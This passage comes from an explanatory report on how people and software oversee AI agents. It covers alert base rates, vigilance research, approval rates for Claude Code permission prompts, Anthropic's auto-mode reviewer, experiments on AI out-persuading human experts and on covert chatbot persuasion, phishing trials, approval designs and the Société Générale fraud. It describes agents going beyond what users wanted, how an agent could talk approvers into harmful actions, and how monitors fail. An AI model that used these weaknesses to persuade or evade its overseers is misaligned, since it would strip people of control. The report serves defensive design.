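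Alerts are a poor guide to the number of attacks. After an intruder took over one of the centre's servers in 2021, the server's activity set off more than 1,000 alerts, but the network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks. The centre runs an unusually open research network, and Yang and colleagues don't expect their results to apply to every SOC. Teuwen and Zambon's total is also higher than what analysts faced, because it includes rules that the SOC normally turns off for being too noisy.

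Other organisations can receive far fewer alerts. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) cites a median of roughly 100 a day per organisation, but notes that volumes vary by orders of magnitude and that no standard benchmark exists. A Ponemon Institute survey of 649 practitioners (BriefGlance, *AI Overload*, 2026) gives an average of 4,330 a day, of which staff investigate 37%. A company selling AI for security operations paid for the survey, according to TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026). In the study of the internet company, people needed 10 to 20 minutes to investigate a serious alert, so one person could handle 24 to 48 in an eight-hour day.

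### Reducing the number of alarms

Ranking alerts lets analysts spend their limited time on the most suspicious ones. Uetz and colleagues tested a method that scores an alert higher if its rule is severe, if it is rare or irregular, or if many alerts or many kinds of alert affect the same machine or user at about the same time. Across eight datasets, mostly from test networks, the method ranked a real alert above a randomly chosen false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% for ranking by severity alone.

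This is a large improvement, but the base rate still matters. If one real alert arrives with 10,000 false ones, a 92% score means about 800 false alerts rank above it on average, compared with 2,800 when ranking by severity. The team has some margin, because an attack often sets off several alerts and an analyst needs to recognise only one.

Another common response to a noisy rule is to add an exclusion, which makes the rule ignore a particular harmless situation. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% were still in force after three years. Each exclusion may be sensible when added, but together they can leave a growing range of activity that never raises an alarm. SigmaHQ has no limit on the total amount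 its rules may ignore.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents investigate alerts. The agents received 1,247 alerts from a recorded attack on a test network and could search the surrounding logs. Across five common ways of organising them, the agents missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the 225 attack-related alerts. When searches returned no records, agents in four of the five setups dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts. They treated an empty result as evidence that the alert was harmless, although it may only mean that the search was too narrow or, in a real organisation, that the log was incomplete.

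Having an agent review its own work often made its decisions worse. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions but turned 79 right ones into errors. In the researchers' own design, AIDA, one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it and a third judges the dispute. AIDA requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it to a person, and it missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts.

AIDA's published scores imply that it also passed on about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, a false-alarm rate of 1.2%. This adds little work in a test where 18% of the alerts relate to an attack. At the supercomputing centre's rate of 0.01%, a million alerts would include 100 real ones. With the same error rates, AIDA would pass on 97 of those and roughly 11,700 harmless ones. People would have far fewer alerts to check, but fewer than one in 100 would be real. The comparison is rough because the two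 studies label alerts differently, and nearly all the attack alerts in the AIDA test came from just two detection rules.

Li and colleagues report more encouraging results from actual use. Their system, SherAgent, traces an alert back to its cause in under four minutes, for less than $0.10. It processed 53,849 alerts over several months, and manual checks of 980 cases found a success rate above 96%. The company's earlier AI tool had a high self-reported success rate, but human auditors could confirm only 64.7%.

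People also make mistakes about individual alarms. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), 12 employees of one SOC judged real alarms from their own workplace. They judged 83% correctly but seldom gave a correct justification.

### Harm that looks like ordinary work

Intruders often avoid alarms by using programs that staff already use on a system every day, a technique called "living off the land" (LOTL). In February 2024, CISA, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies published *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL*, which warns that intruders can use these tools to disguise their activity as normal system and network behaviour. According to NCSC New Zealand's *Joint Guidance*, the advice draws on real incidents, authorised test attacks by the agencies and work with industry. Industrial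 Cyber's *Transnational cybersecurity agencies publish joint guidance on identifying, mitigating living-off-the-land techniques* reports that even organisations with more mature security struggle to distinguish malicious from legitimate activity.

The formula for alarms shows why imitation works. If harmful records are exactly as likely to set off an alarm as harmless ones, then *t* equals *f*, and the probability that an alarm is right falls to the base rate, which is 2 in 100,000 in Axelsson's example. An alarm then provides no information about whether a record is harmful, however few alarms there are.

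ExecutiveGov's *NSA, Partners Release Joint Guidance on Mitigating Living-Off-the-Land Threats* reports that the agencies recommend better logging and a baseline, which is a record of what is normal. With a baseline, defenders can notice when an account uses a legitimate tool at an unusual time or for an unusual purpose. In the office, the company could record which colleagues the agent normally writes to and how often. If the agent normally writes only to the accounts team, its first message to a negotiator would stand out, even though the policy allows it.

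An AI agent's work changes with each request, so its baseline may have to be broad. An attacker could also train a detector to treat illegitimate activity as normal, as Axelsson noted. If the agent writes to the negotiator every day about suppliers, a message that falsely reports late deliveries would have the usual sender, recipient, length and subject. To identify the report as false, someone would have to compare it with the supplier's actual delivery dates.

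## Experiments with people who watch and approve

A person has to look up the supplier's delivery dates and answer the agent's approval requests. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how people watch for rare events. Experiments on how people answer requests from AI agents and how well AI systems persuade people are much more recent.

### Attention over a long watch

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were well trained and highly motivated, but the longer they watched, the more signals they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. His "Clock Test" (1948) simulated a radar display with a pointer that moved in steady steps and occasionally made a double jump. Observers pressed a button when they saw a double jump. According to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat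 the Mackworth Clock*, the double jumps came about 12 times per half-hour, and a watch usually lasted two hours.

*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on the monitoring duties of tank crews, reports that detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and more slowly after that. Many later experiments found a similar decline, which was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

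*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, notes that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline in Mackworth's experiments. Urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect, so a company that only reminds its managers to read every request carefully is relying on a remedy that failed. In a similar experiment in 1958, Jenkins found that a 30-second break every five minutes helped a great deal.

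Researchers still disagree about what gets worse during a watch. Many use signal detection theory, in which an observer reports a signal only when the evidence for it exceeds a threshold. The observer's sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the average evidence with a signal and without one, measured in standard deviations. Suppose *d′* is 2 and the evidence follows a bell curve in both cases. With the threshold halfway between the two averages, the observer detects 84% of signals and raises a false alarm on 16% of harmless events. If the threshold rises by one standard deviation, detections fall to 50% and false alarms to about 2%. The observer now misses many more signals but can still tell them apart from harmless events just as well.

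Many experiments have found a higher threshold and no loss of sensitivity, perhaps because observers learn how rare the signals are. Sensitivity seems to fall mainly in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals and a fast stream of events. *The vigilance decrement* discusses another possible cause, that observers look away or think about something else for part of the watch. The cause matters for approvals because a break may help a manager whose mind has wandered, but it won't change what the manager has learned about how rare harmful requests are.

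The timing of the decline may be different in an office. Mackworth's observers had to catch a brief event, whereas an approval request stays on the screen until the manager answers it. Some experiments with very complex displays found little or no decline over several hours, although observers missed signals throughout.

### Rare targets

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even when they can examine images at their own pace. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with a simulated search of airport baggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people in that study missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

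Experience doesn't remove the effect. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists examined the same cancers in two settings, one with the low cancer rate of ordinary screening and one with a much higher rate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on people who played a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items, 30 of them extremely rare.

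| Searchers | Missed when targets were more common | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| People searching simulated baggage | 7% (targets in 50% of images) | 30% (targets in 1%) |
| Expert readers of mammograms | 12% (raised rate of cancer) | 30% (ordinary screening rate) |
| Players of a baggage-screening game | 8% (items that appeared more than 1% of the time) | 73% (items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time) |

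The mammogram study is the most useful of these for judging workplaces, because the readers were professionals and the cancers were identical in both settings. In the game, the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise.

Some of the misses may come from haste. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people speed up when targets are rare, and that many misses disappear if they can correct their last answer. This suggests holding an approved message for a minute so that the manager can withdraw consent. Most other remedies have worked poorly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a study in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including forcing people to answer more slowly. The only one that improved detection of rare targets was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people received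 feedback, but this also increased false alarms.

Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested the same effect with email. Participants did simulated clerical work that involved 300 emails containing sensitive personal information. Depending on the participant, 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails (3, 15 or 60) were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Three attacks are too few to judge any one participant, so the result applies only to the group.

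When software removes most attacks, the remaining ones become rarer and people become worse at catching them. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox". A security team that already faces mostly false alarms may therefore become more likely to dismiss the real ones.

How automation affects approvals depends on which requests it removes. If software blocks harmful requests, they make up a smaller share of what the manager sees, and the manager may get worse at catching the rest. If it automatically approves harmless requests, harmful ones make up a larger share, which should make the manager better at catching them. Flowsh reduces the number of approval requests and could help in this way, but its tests involved no real approvers.

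### How often people approve an agent's requests

Claude Code is Anthropic's AI agent for programming. In early 2026, its default setting required the user to approve every file change and command, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these approval prompts. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August.

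A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 of them are harmful. A manager who reads every request and rejects exactly those 30 approves 97%. A manager who rejects 30 requests at random has the same approval rate but catches only about one of the harmful ones. To tell the two managers apart, the company has to know which requests were harmful.

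Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, so they don't agree to everything. But people can reject a plan for many reasons besides safety, and the rejection rate doesn't show how carefully they read individual requests. More worryingly, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that approve some commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to let through almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. The interruptions alone gave these users a reason to loosen the policy, so the agent didn't have to persuade them.

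Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it knew the right answer to a permission prompt. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it caused no harm.

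Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. About 17% rejected it early in a session, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The difference fits the research on vigilance, although people who approve quickly may be more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt.

The experiment is strong evidence that approval prompts can fail badly, because every tester faced a command they should have rejected. It may overstate how often approval prompts fail in real work, since the testers had no code of their own to lose and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much damage. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which supported a product change that lets its agent work longer without interruption.

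### What Anthropic changed

The company's answer was "auto mode", introduced in March 2026, in which software makes most of the permission decisions:

1. Fixed rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project's own folder.
2. A second AI model reviews the remaining actions against more than twenty rules about what to block, such as irreversible deletions or sending internal data outside.
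3. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user.

On August 14, auto mode became the default on several of Anthropic's subscription plans. In the experiment with the testers, the automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline as sessions got longer.

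The reviewer did less well on requests from actual work. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted, and an earlier version of the reviewer missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work has not necessarily agreed to an irreversible deletion. The reviewer blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

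Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in the users or their tasks could explain part of the gap. The company still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to live systems, where a missed problem would do the most harm.

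### AI against skilled human persuaders

In these tests, nobody argued with the testers about the dangerous command. An agent that can write to its manager may also explain why the manager should agree. The best evidence on how persuasive such arguments can be comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

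In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with an AI model or a human who tried to persuade them, without being told which. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Afterwards they rated the proposal again, and the researchers compared the change in their ratings with that of a control group, which had chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

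| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, received pay for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For a second experiment, 43 of them practised against the AI and looked at what it would have said in their earlier conversations. Their results improved by only one point, which could have been due to chance.

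The AI's lead seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups this number strongly predicted how far opinions moved.

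Accuracy mattered much less, since accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false. A manager who judges an agent's explanation by how well informed it sounds could easily be persuaded by false claims too.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

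Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. This fading matters for elections but offers little protection for approvals, because the manager only has to agree long enough to press the button.

### Covert and open persuasion

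A persuasive conversation has no effect if it never happens. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied 3,160 registered voters from three US states who used a specially built chatbot. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly divided them into three groups for the next eight weeks:

- One group's chatbot argued against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.
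- A control group used the chatbot without that instruction.
- The last group also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their view of the policy.

The covert arguments moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, while the one open conversation moved it by 21 points. The 95% confidence interval for the covert figure runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so on this measure the effect could be zero. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert arguments had a small but statistically significant effect, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

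Lack of opportunity explains part of the difference. The chatbot raised the policy in only about 3.4% of conversations in the covert group, and 40% of that group never encountered it, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. But even people who received the covert arguments changed their views much less than people in the open conversation. Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained discussion. The passages about the policy had a median length of 54 words per conversation in the covert group, compared with 212 in the open one.

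The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but measured the covert effect sometimes weeks after the last argument. Timing doesn't explain the whole gap, because the covert effect was still less than a third of the open one among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey.

Users in the covert group were also slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

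An approval request resembles the open conversation more than the covert one, because each request raises the subject directly and the manager expects the agent to give a reason. A slow campaign to change the manager's general attitude would be closer to the covert condition. These results suggest that such a campaign would have less effect, at least over eight weeks.

### From voters and donors to staff

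Unlike a manager at work, the participants in these experiments had little to lose by changing their minds about a policy and no rules for what to answer. A manager has a specific decision to make, written criteria, and a job that may depend on getting the decision right. Managers can also often check the facts, which is harder for an opinion about what the government should do.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI was more persuasive than humans even among people who knew more about an issue, where its lead was 5.4 points, compared with 7.0 points among those who knew relatively little. This suggests caution, but none of the participants was applying an organisation's rules, so the experiments can't show how much those rules would help.

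Phishing provides the nearest evidence from workplaces. A phishing attack uses a deceptive message to get someone to open a harmful link or reveal a password. Staff usually know the rules about such messages, and many have had training. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses a trial with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare organisation in California. The organisation randomly assigned each employee to one of four kinds of training or to a control group. Over eight months, it sent them simulated phishing emails built around ten different stories. Employees in the training groups who clicked on a link immediately saw a page of training material, while those in the control group saw only an error page.

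Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%. The choice of message mattered far more, since 1 or 2% of recipients clicked on the weakest emails and more than 30% clicked on the strongest. Over the whole study, more than 56% of employees clicked at least once. The organisation also required general security training every year, but employees who had completed it recently did no better than the others.

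One reason is that few people used the training. More than half of training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed fewer than a quarter. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later message, but Ho and colleagues caution that people who finish such lessons may already be more careful.

The trial is strong evidence about ordinary training because it was large and randomised and took place at work. It is weaker evidence about approvals because clicking a link takes less thought than authorising a payment. The emails also did not answer questions or respond to doubts, which an agent talking to its manager could do.

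An office agent could also know more about its reader than most outsiders do. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) asked people how they would respond to AI-written workplace messages with different amounts of personal detail. Participants rated the most personalised messages as more convincing and said they would be more likely to click. Wrong or vague details made them suspicious, but an agent that reads the company's files would often get the details right. Among people who did not intend to click, reporting was also less common relative to deletion when messages were more personalised, which would leave the security team with fewer warnings. These are stated intentions from a survey that told participants its topic, so they don't show how often people would actually click.

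Even a small chance of success per person becomes large when an attacker can try many people. Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono (2025), in *Phishing Susceptibility and the (In-)Effectiveness of Common Anti-Phishing Interventions*, sent simulated phishing emails to 7,044 accounts at a German university hospital. They found a 6.5% probability that a member of staff would interact with the fake login page within 12 hours. If each person's response is independent, the probability that at least one of 69 recipients does so is

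1 − 0.935^69 ≈ 0.99.

If one person refuses an agent's request, the agent can take the same request to someone else. A company can limit this risk by naming in advance who decides each kind of request, and by showing that person any earlier refusal.

### Two-person approval

Two-person approval requires two people to consent before an action goes ahead. It follows the principle Saltzer and Schroeder called separation of privilege. If each person misses 30% of harmful requests and their mistakes are independent, only 9% of harmful requests are missed by both.

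Persuasion can be treated the same way. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48% of the people who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking with the AI. If an agent had the same chance of persuading one signatory, it would have about a 23% chance of persuading two independent ones. This is only an illustration, because approving a request differs from changing a political opinion.

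Independence is hard to achieve. Two managers who read the same summary can make the same mistake, and the second may assume that the first has already checked. Anthropic's experiment gives a rough idea of how much such overlap can matter, with the automatic reviewer as one checker and the human tester as the other:

| | Tester rejected the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic reviewer blocked it | 137 | 800 |
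| Automatic reviewer allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The automatic reviewer allowed 116 dangerous commands. The testers would have rejected about 16 of these if their decisions had been independent of the reviewer's, but they rejected only 6. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The second check would have added little because the testers rejected few commands overall and were even less likely to reject the dangerous ones that the reviewer missed.

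Experiments with pairs of people are not much more encouraging. Wolfe and colleagues had two searchers work together as one of their seven changes, and it did not improve the detection of rare targets. People who work together may influence each other, so this doesn't rule out a benefit from two people who decide separately. Breast screening offers some support for a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images with known cancers did not improve sensitivity over double screening. That makes double screening a reasonable choice, but it doesn't show how much a second signatory would add to an office approval.

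A second signature is most useful when both managers decide before either sees the other's answer and, if possible, start from different evidence. This takes more staff time and delays the work, so it makes sense mainly for decisions that are rare, expensive or hard to reverse.

### Separation of duties

Separation of duties divides a process so that no single person can complete it. One employee might add a supplier to the records, another approve its invoice and a third release the payment. To pay a false supplier, someone would have to deceive or recruit several people with different jobs. In two-person approval, by contrast, both people judge the same request.

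The company can also let an AI agent make a request without letting it write the explanation that the approver reads. If the office agent chooses the message, describes the risk and summarises the background, the manager sees the whole decision as the agent presents it. A separate program could instead show the manager the exact message, its recipient and the relevant invoice, taken directly from the company's records.

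Anthropic designed its automatic reviewer on this principle. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue it into a bad decision. It also doesn't receive tool results, because those may contain text from outsiders. In Anthropic's tests, a version that received both the explanations and the tool results performed worse on cases where the agent had gone too far.

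This is direct evidence for withholding the agent's account from an AI reviewer, though the test set was small. It may not apply to human reviewers, who may need some explanation to understand an unfamiliar request. The hospital and persuasion trials tested individuals, and none compared organisations with and without separated duties. The case for separating duties therefore depends more on reasoning about how fraud and error work than on controlled experiments.

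### Fixed criteria

Fixed criteria specify in advance what a request must satisfy. The manager might approve a reminder only if the invoice is overdue, the amount matches the record and no dispute is open. An agent can still give other reasons, but they shouldn't affect the decision.

The strictest criteria can be applied without a person. Anthropic has a category of "hard denies" for actions such as sending secrets outside, which the automatic reviewer is designed never to approve. Users who want such an action have to leave auto mode or do it themselves. The reviewer is still a model, so it can misclassify an action. A rule that software can check exactly, such as a list of permitted recipients, is more dependable but covers fewer kinds of harm.

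A company can also limit how an agent makes its case, for example with a short form that has one field for each criterion. The test of the slowed-down AI suggests this would help somewhat. Limiting the AI to human length and speed reduced its effect by 4.2 points, but it was still as persuasive as the coached debaters.

Criteria work only if people apply them, and most employees at UC San Diego Health clicked at least once despite repeated instruction in what to look for. The German trial suggests that it helps to show people the relevant judgment when they act. Moving the fake emails to the spam folder, or marking them with an explicit phishing warning, reduced interaction with the login page by 81 to 94%, and disabling links reduced it by 61%. A general label such as "[EXTERNAL]" had no significant effect when it appeared only in the subject line or only beside the sender's name.

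The strongest of these measures depend on software having already recognised the message as dangerous. The results show that a specific warning can change what people do, so such warnings may help with requests that break a known rule. A harmful request that looks ordinary would not trigger the warning.

### Independent channels for checking claims

An independent channel lets the approver check a claim without relying on whoever made it. If the office agent says a supplier has changed its bank account, the manager can call the supplier on a number from an old contract. If the agent says an invoice is overdue, the manager can open the invoice.

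The case for requiring staff to verify an agent's claims through another channel is partly indirect. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones during a conversation, so reading the agent's explanation more closely is unlikely to be enough. *Engineered Persuasion* concludes that people should treat personal details as claims to verify, not as proof that a message is genuine. Neither study tested whether staff make better decisions when this check is required, or how often they would skip it when busy.

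Whether a channel is independent depends partly on the agent's permissions. In the office's access matrix, the agent can read the invoice folder but not change it, so an invoice there is good evidence against a false statement by the agent. A log entry the agent wrote is not good evidence, and neither is confirmation from a colleague who learned the fact from the agent.

The company can't check some claims against any record, such as a claim that a supplier is likely to become unreliable next year. For decisions that depend on such predictions, it can still require two signatures or limit the amount at stake.

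## Case reports from a bank, a retailer and a software project

Most of the experiments on approval and persuasion lasted minutes, and the participants had little at stake. Investigations of real failures show how organisations handled warnings over weeks or years, when a mistake could be very expensive. Three cases have especially detailed public records: a trading fraud at the French bank Société Générale, the theft of card data from the US retailer Target, and a backdoor (a hidden way in) in XZ Utils, a free data-compression program.

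### A hidden bet of €49 billion

In January 2008, Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion through unauthorised trades by one employee, Jérôme Kerviel. The most complete account is *Mission Green* (2008), the final report of the bank's internal inspectors.

Kerviel traded turbo warrants, which let clients bet that a share or an index would rise or fall. His job was to quote prices for these products and offset the bank's risk, for example with futures (contracts to trade at a set price on a later date). He could also profit from small price differences between similar products. According to Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008), the bank allowed such traders to bet on the direction of the market only if the bets were residual, brief and within strict limits.

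Kerviel's own bets started in 2005 at up to €15 million. In 2007 he twice built up bets of about €30 billion that share indexes would fall, and over the year he made a hidden profit of €1.5 billion. Between 2 and 18 January 2008, he bet €49 billion that indexes would rise. Closing that position cost the bank €6.4 billion, or €4.9 billion after subtracting the earlier profit.

Kerviel hid his bets behind fictitious trades in the opposite direction. His desk had a risk limit of €125 million on its net position, which is purchases minus sales. Suppose a trader buys €30 billion of futures and records a €30 billion sale that never took place. The system calculates a net position of zero, but if the market falls by 10%, the bank loses €3 billion. The inspectors found that Kerviel's manager checked the net limit satisfactorily, but the check failed because it relied on false records. A gross limit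 would have applied to purchases and sales added together, which come to €60 billion in this example.

### What the trader was allowed to do

The inspectors found no sign that Kerviel had used a colleague's account without that person's knowledge. The bank's software accepted his entries, although the bank's rules forbade many of them.

| Act | Did the software allow it? | Did the bank's rules allow it? |
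|---|---|---|
| Quoting prices for turbo warrants and offsetting the risk | yes | yes |
| Cancelling or correcting a recorded trade | yes | yes, for a genuine reason |
| Betting on the market's direction within a single day | yes | not part of his job, but his manager tolerated it |
| Entering temporary corrections to the value of his trades | yes | normally reserved for trading assistants |
| Holding huge bets overnight | yes | no |
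| Recording fictitious trades | yes | no |
| Supporting his explanations with forged emails | not a matter for the trading software | no |

Kerviel's trades went through channels that the bank's software permitted, but the bank's written rules prohibited his hidden bets, fictitious trades and forgeries. Following the principle of least privilege, the bank could have removed his access to the valuation corrections without disrupting his legitimate work, but it could not simply have removed his ability to trade futures, because he needed them to offset risk.

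His manager's tolerance made the rules even less clear. The two had exchanged emails about his one-day bets since November 2004. In July 2005, the manager found an overnight position of about €10 million in Allianz shares and reprimanded him informally, but did not discover the fictitious trades that hid it.

### Seventy-four alerts

The inspectors counted any email exchange as an alert if it involved a control team and revealed an anomaly in Kerviel's trades. The tables in the interim report of February 2008 add up to 75 alerts. The final report, three months later, lists 74, dated from June 2006 to January 2008. Of these, 39 were directly linked to the fraud, 25 were indirectly linked, and 10 had no established link.

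| Control | Alerts | Directly linked | How staff handled them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market risk limits | 25 | 2 | blamed recurring recording problems and made sure the figures returned to normal |
| Comparison of trading results with the accounts | 13 | 12 | accepted Kerviel's explanations, even improbable ones |
| Comparison of trading records with back-office records | 10 | 9 | followed procedure but did not verify his answers |
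| Review of accounting balances | 7 | 0 | checked only that internal data explained the balances |
| Checks on newly entered trades | 6 | 3 | followed procedure but did not verify his answers |
| Comparison of records between group companies | 5 | 5 | accepted that someone had entered the wrong trading partner |
| Six other controls | 8 | 8 | mostly settled the immediate discrepancy; one led to the discovery |

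In May 2007, staff noticed a trade due to mature on a Saturday. In June, they found discrepancies of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion between the bank and a subsidiary. One of the 39 directly linked alerts came from Kerviel himself, who asked why his brokerage fees were so high.

The inspectors found only three cases in which control staff had not followed procedures that could have revealed the fraud. Otherwise, staff asked about a discrepancy, received an answer and saw the discrepancy disappear when Kerviel cancelled or changed the trade. The procedures did not explicitly tell them to check whether his answer was true or to inform a superior, even when the amounts were very large. The accounting firm PwC (2008), which the bank's board hired to review the weaknesses, concluded that the bank had confused resolving discrepancies with checking the explanations for them.

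About a dozen teams handled the alerts, and the bank had no systematic way to bring the alerts together. It also had no check on cancelled trades or on the gross size of positions. PwC noted that the inspectors had identified some of the weaknesses before the fraud came to light, but the bank had been slow to fix them.

Kerviel's managers had further warnings. In April and May 2007, staff from the bank's operations division told two of them about anomalies that he had not explained coherently, and neither reacted. In November, the futures exchange Eurex sent two letters asking about his trading. In one question, it mentioned purchases of 6,000 contracts, worth nearly €1.2 billion, in two hours. The compliance department forwarded his explanation to his direct manager, who did not follow it up. His official earnings also rose from €7 million in 2006 to €43 million in 2007. He attributed €25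 million of that to a legitimate trading strategy, but the inspectors calculated that it had earned him about €3 million.

Nobody supervised Kerviel directly from January 2007, when his manager resigned, until the post was filled in April. In March, he approved the results of his main trading account himself. By the end of that month, his hidden position had reached about €5.5 billion. The new manager had no trading experience and did not use the database of daily trades, which the inspectors believed would have revealed the fraud.

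### How the bank found the fraud

On 7 January 2008, a daily risk report showed an exposure to a small broker so large that staff suspected an error. The exposure came from eight fictitious trades that Kerviel had recorded to hide his 2007 profit. The next day a controller asked Kerviel about it, and she later admitted to the inspectors that she had not understood his answer. After he cancelled the trades on 9 January, the warning disappeared from the report and the risk team considered the matter closed.

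However, another team had received a copy of the records on 8 January, before Kerviel cancelled the trades. The team used this copy to calculate how much capital the bank had to hold, and on 15 January the result was far too high. Controllers spent the next two days asking Kerviel and each other for explanations. One emailed colleagues asking them to investigate the "hyper significant values", and later described the email as overzealous because another team had already verified the trades.

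At a meeting on 17 January, Kerviel said that the trades were really with a different bank. The next day he supplied a forged email to support this. Senior staff still did not understand his account, so on Saturday 19 January one of them called the other bank and learned that the trades did not exist. By 20 January, Kerviel's bank had found the €49 billion position.

The bank questioned Kerviel for days without settling the matter, then settled it with one call through an independent channel. The delay was probably expensive, because he was building up the position during the same period. A call to the small broker on 8 January could have exposed the false trades in time to limit the damage.

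The inspectors also found signs that a trading assistant had helped Kerviel. The assistant had entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades and sometimes passed Kerviel's explanations on to other teams. The assistant worked for a separate division, as separation of duties requires, but this protects the bank only if the second person acts independently. The inspectors could not question the assistant because of the criminal investigation, and left it to the courts to decide whether he was an accomplice.

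### What the bank changed

Société Générale's *Report of the Board of Directors to the General Shareholders Meeting* (2008) describes a programme that would cost more than €100 million over two years and occupy nearly 200 people. The bank introduced limits on the gross size of positions, checks on cancelled and changed trades, clearer rules for passing alerts to managers, and closer monitoring of holidays, which Kerviel had been reluctant to take. It also planned to stop traders from changing records in control staff's software.

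PwC examined ten early measures at the end of April 2008, in businesses that employed 41% of the traders. Several were working, but others were incomplete. Technical problems had prevented the bank from introducing a check on the cash that futures trades required. Some of the new reports listed routine trades alongside unusual ones, which made extra work for the people checking them, so PwC recommended adjusting the criteria.

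Some of these changes improved what the software could detect or prevent, while others addressed how people responded. The new design would automatically involve both the trader's and the controller's managers, so they could ask for more evidence when an explanation was unsatisfactory.

### Target's unanswered warnings

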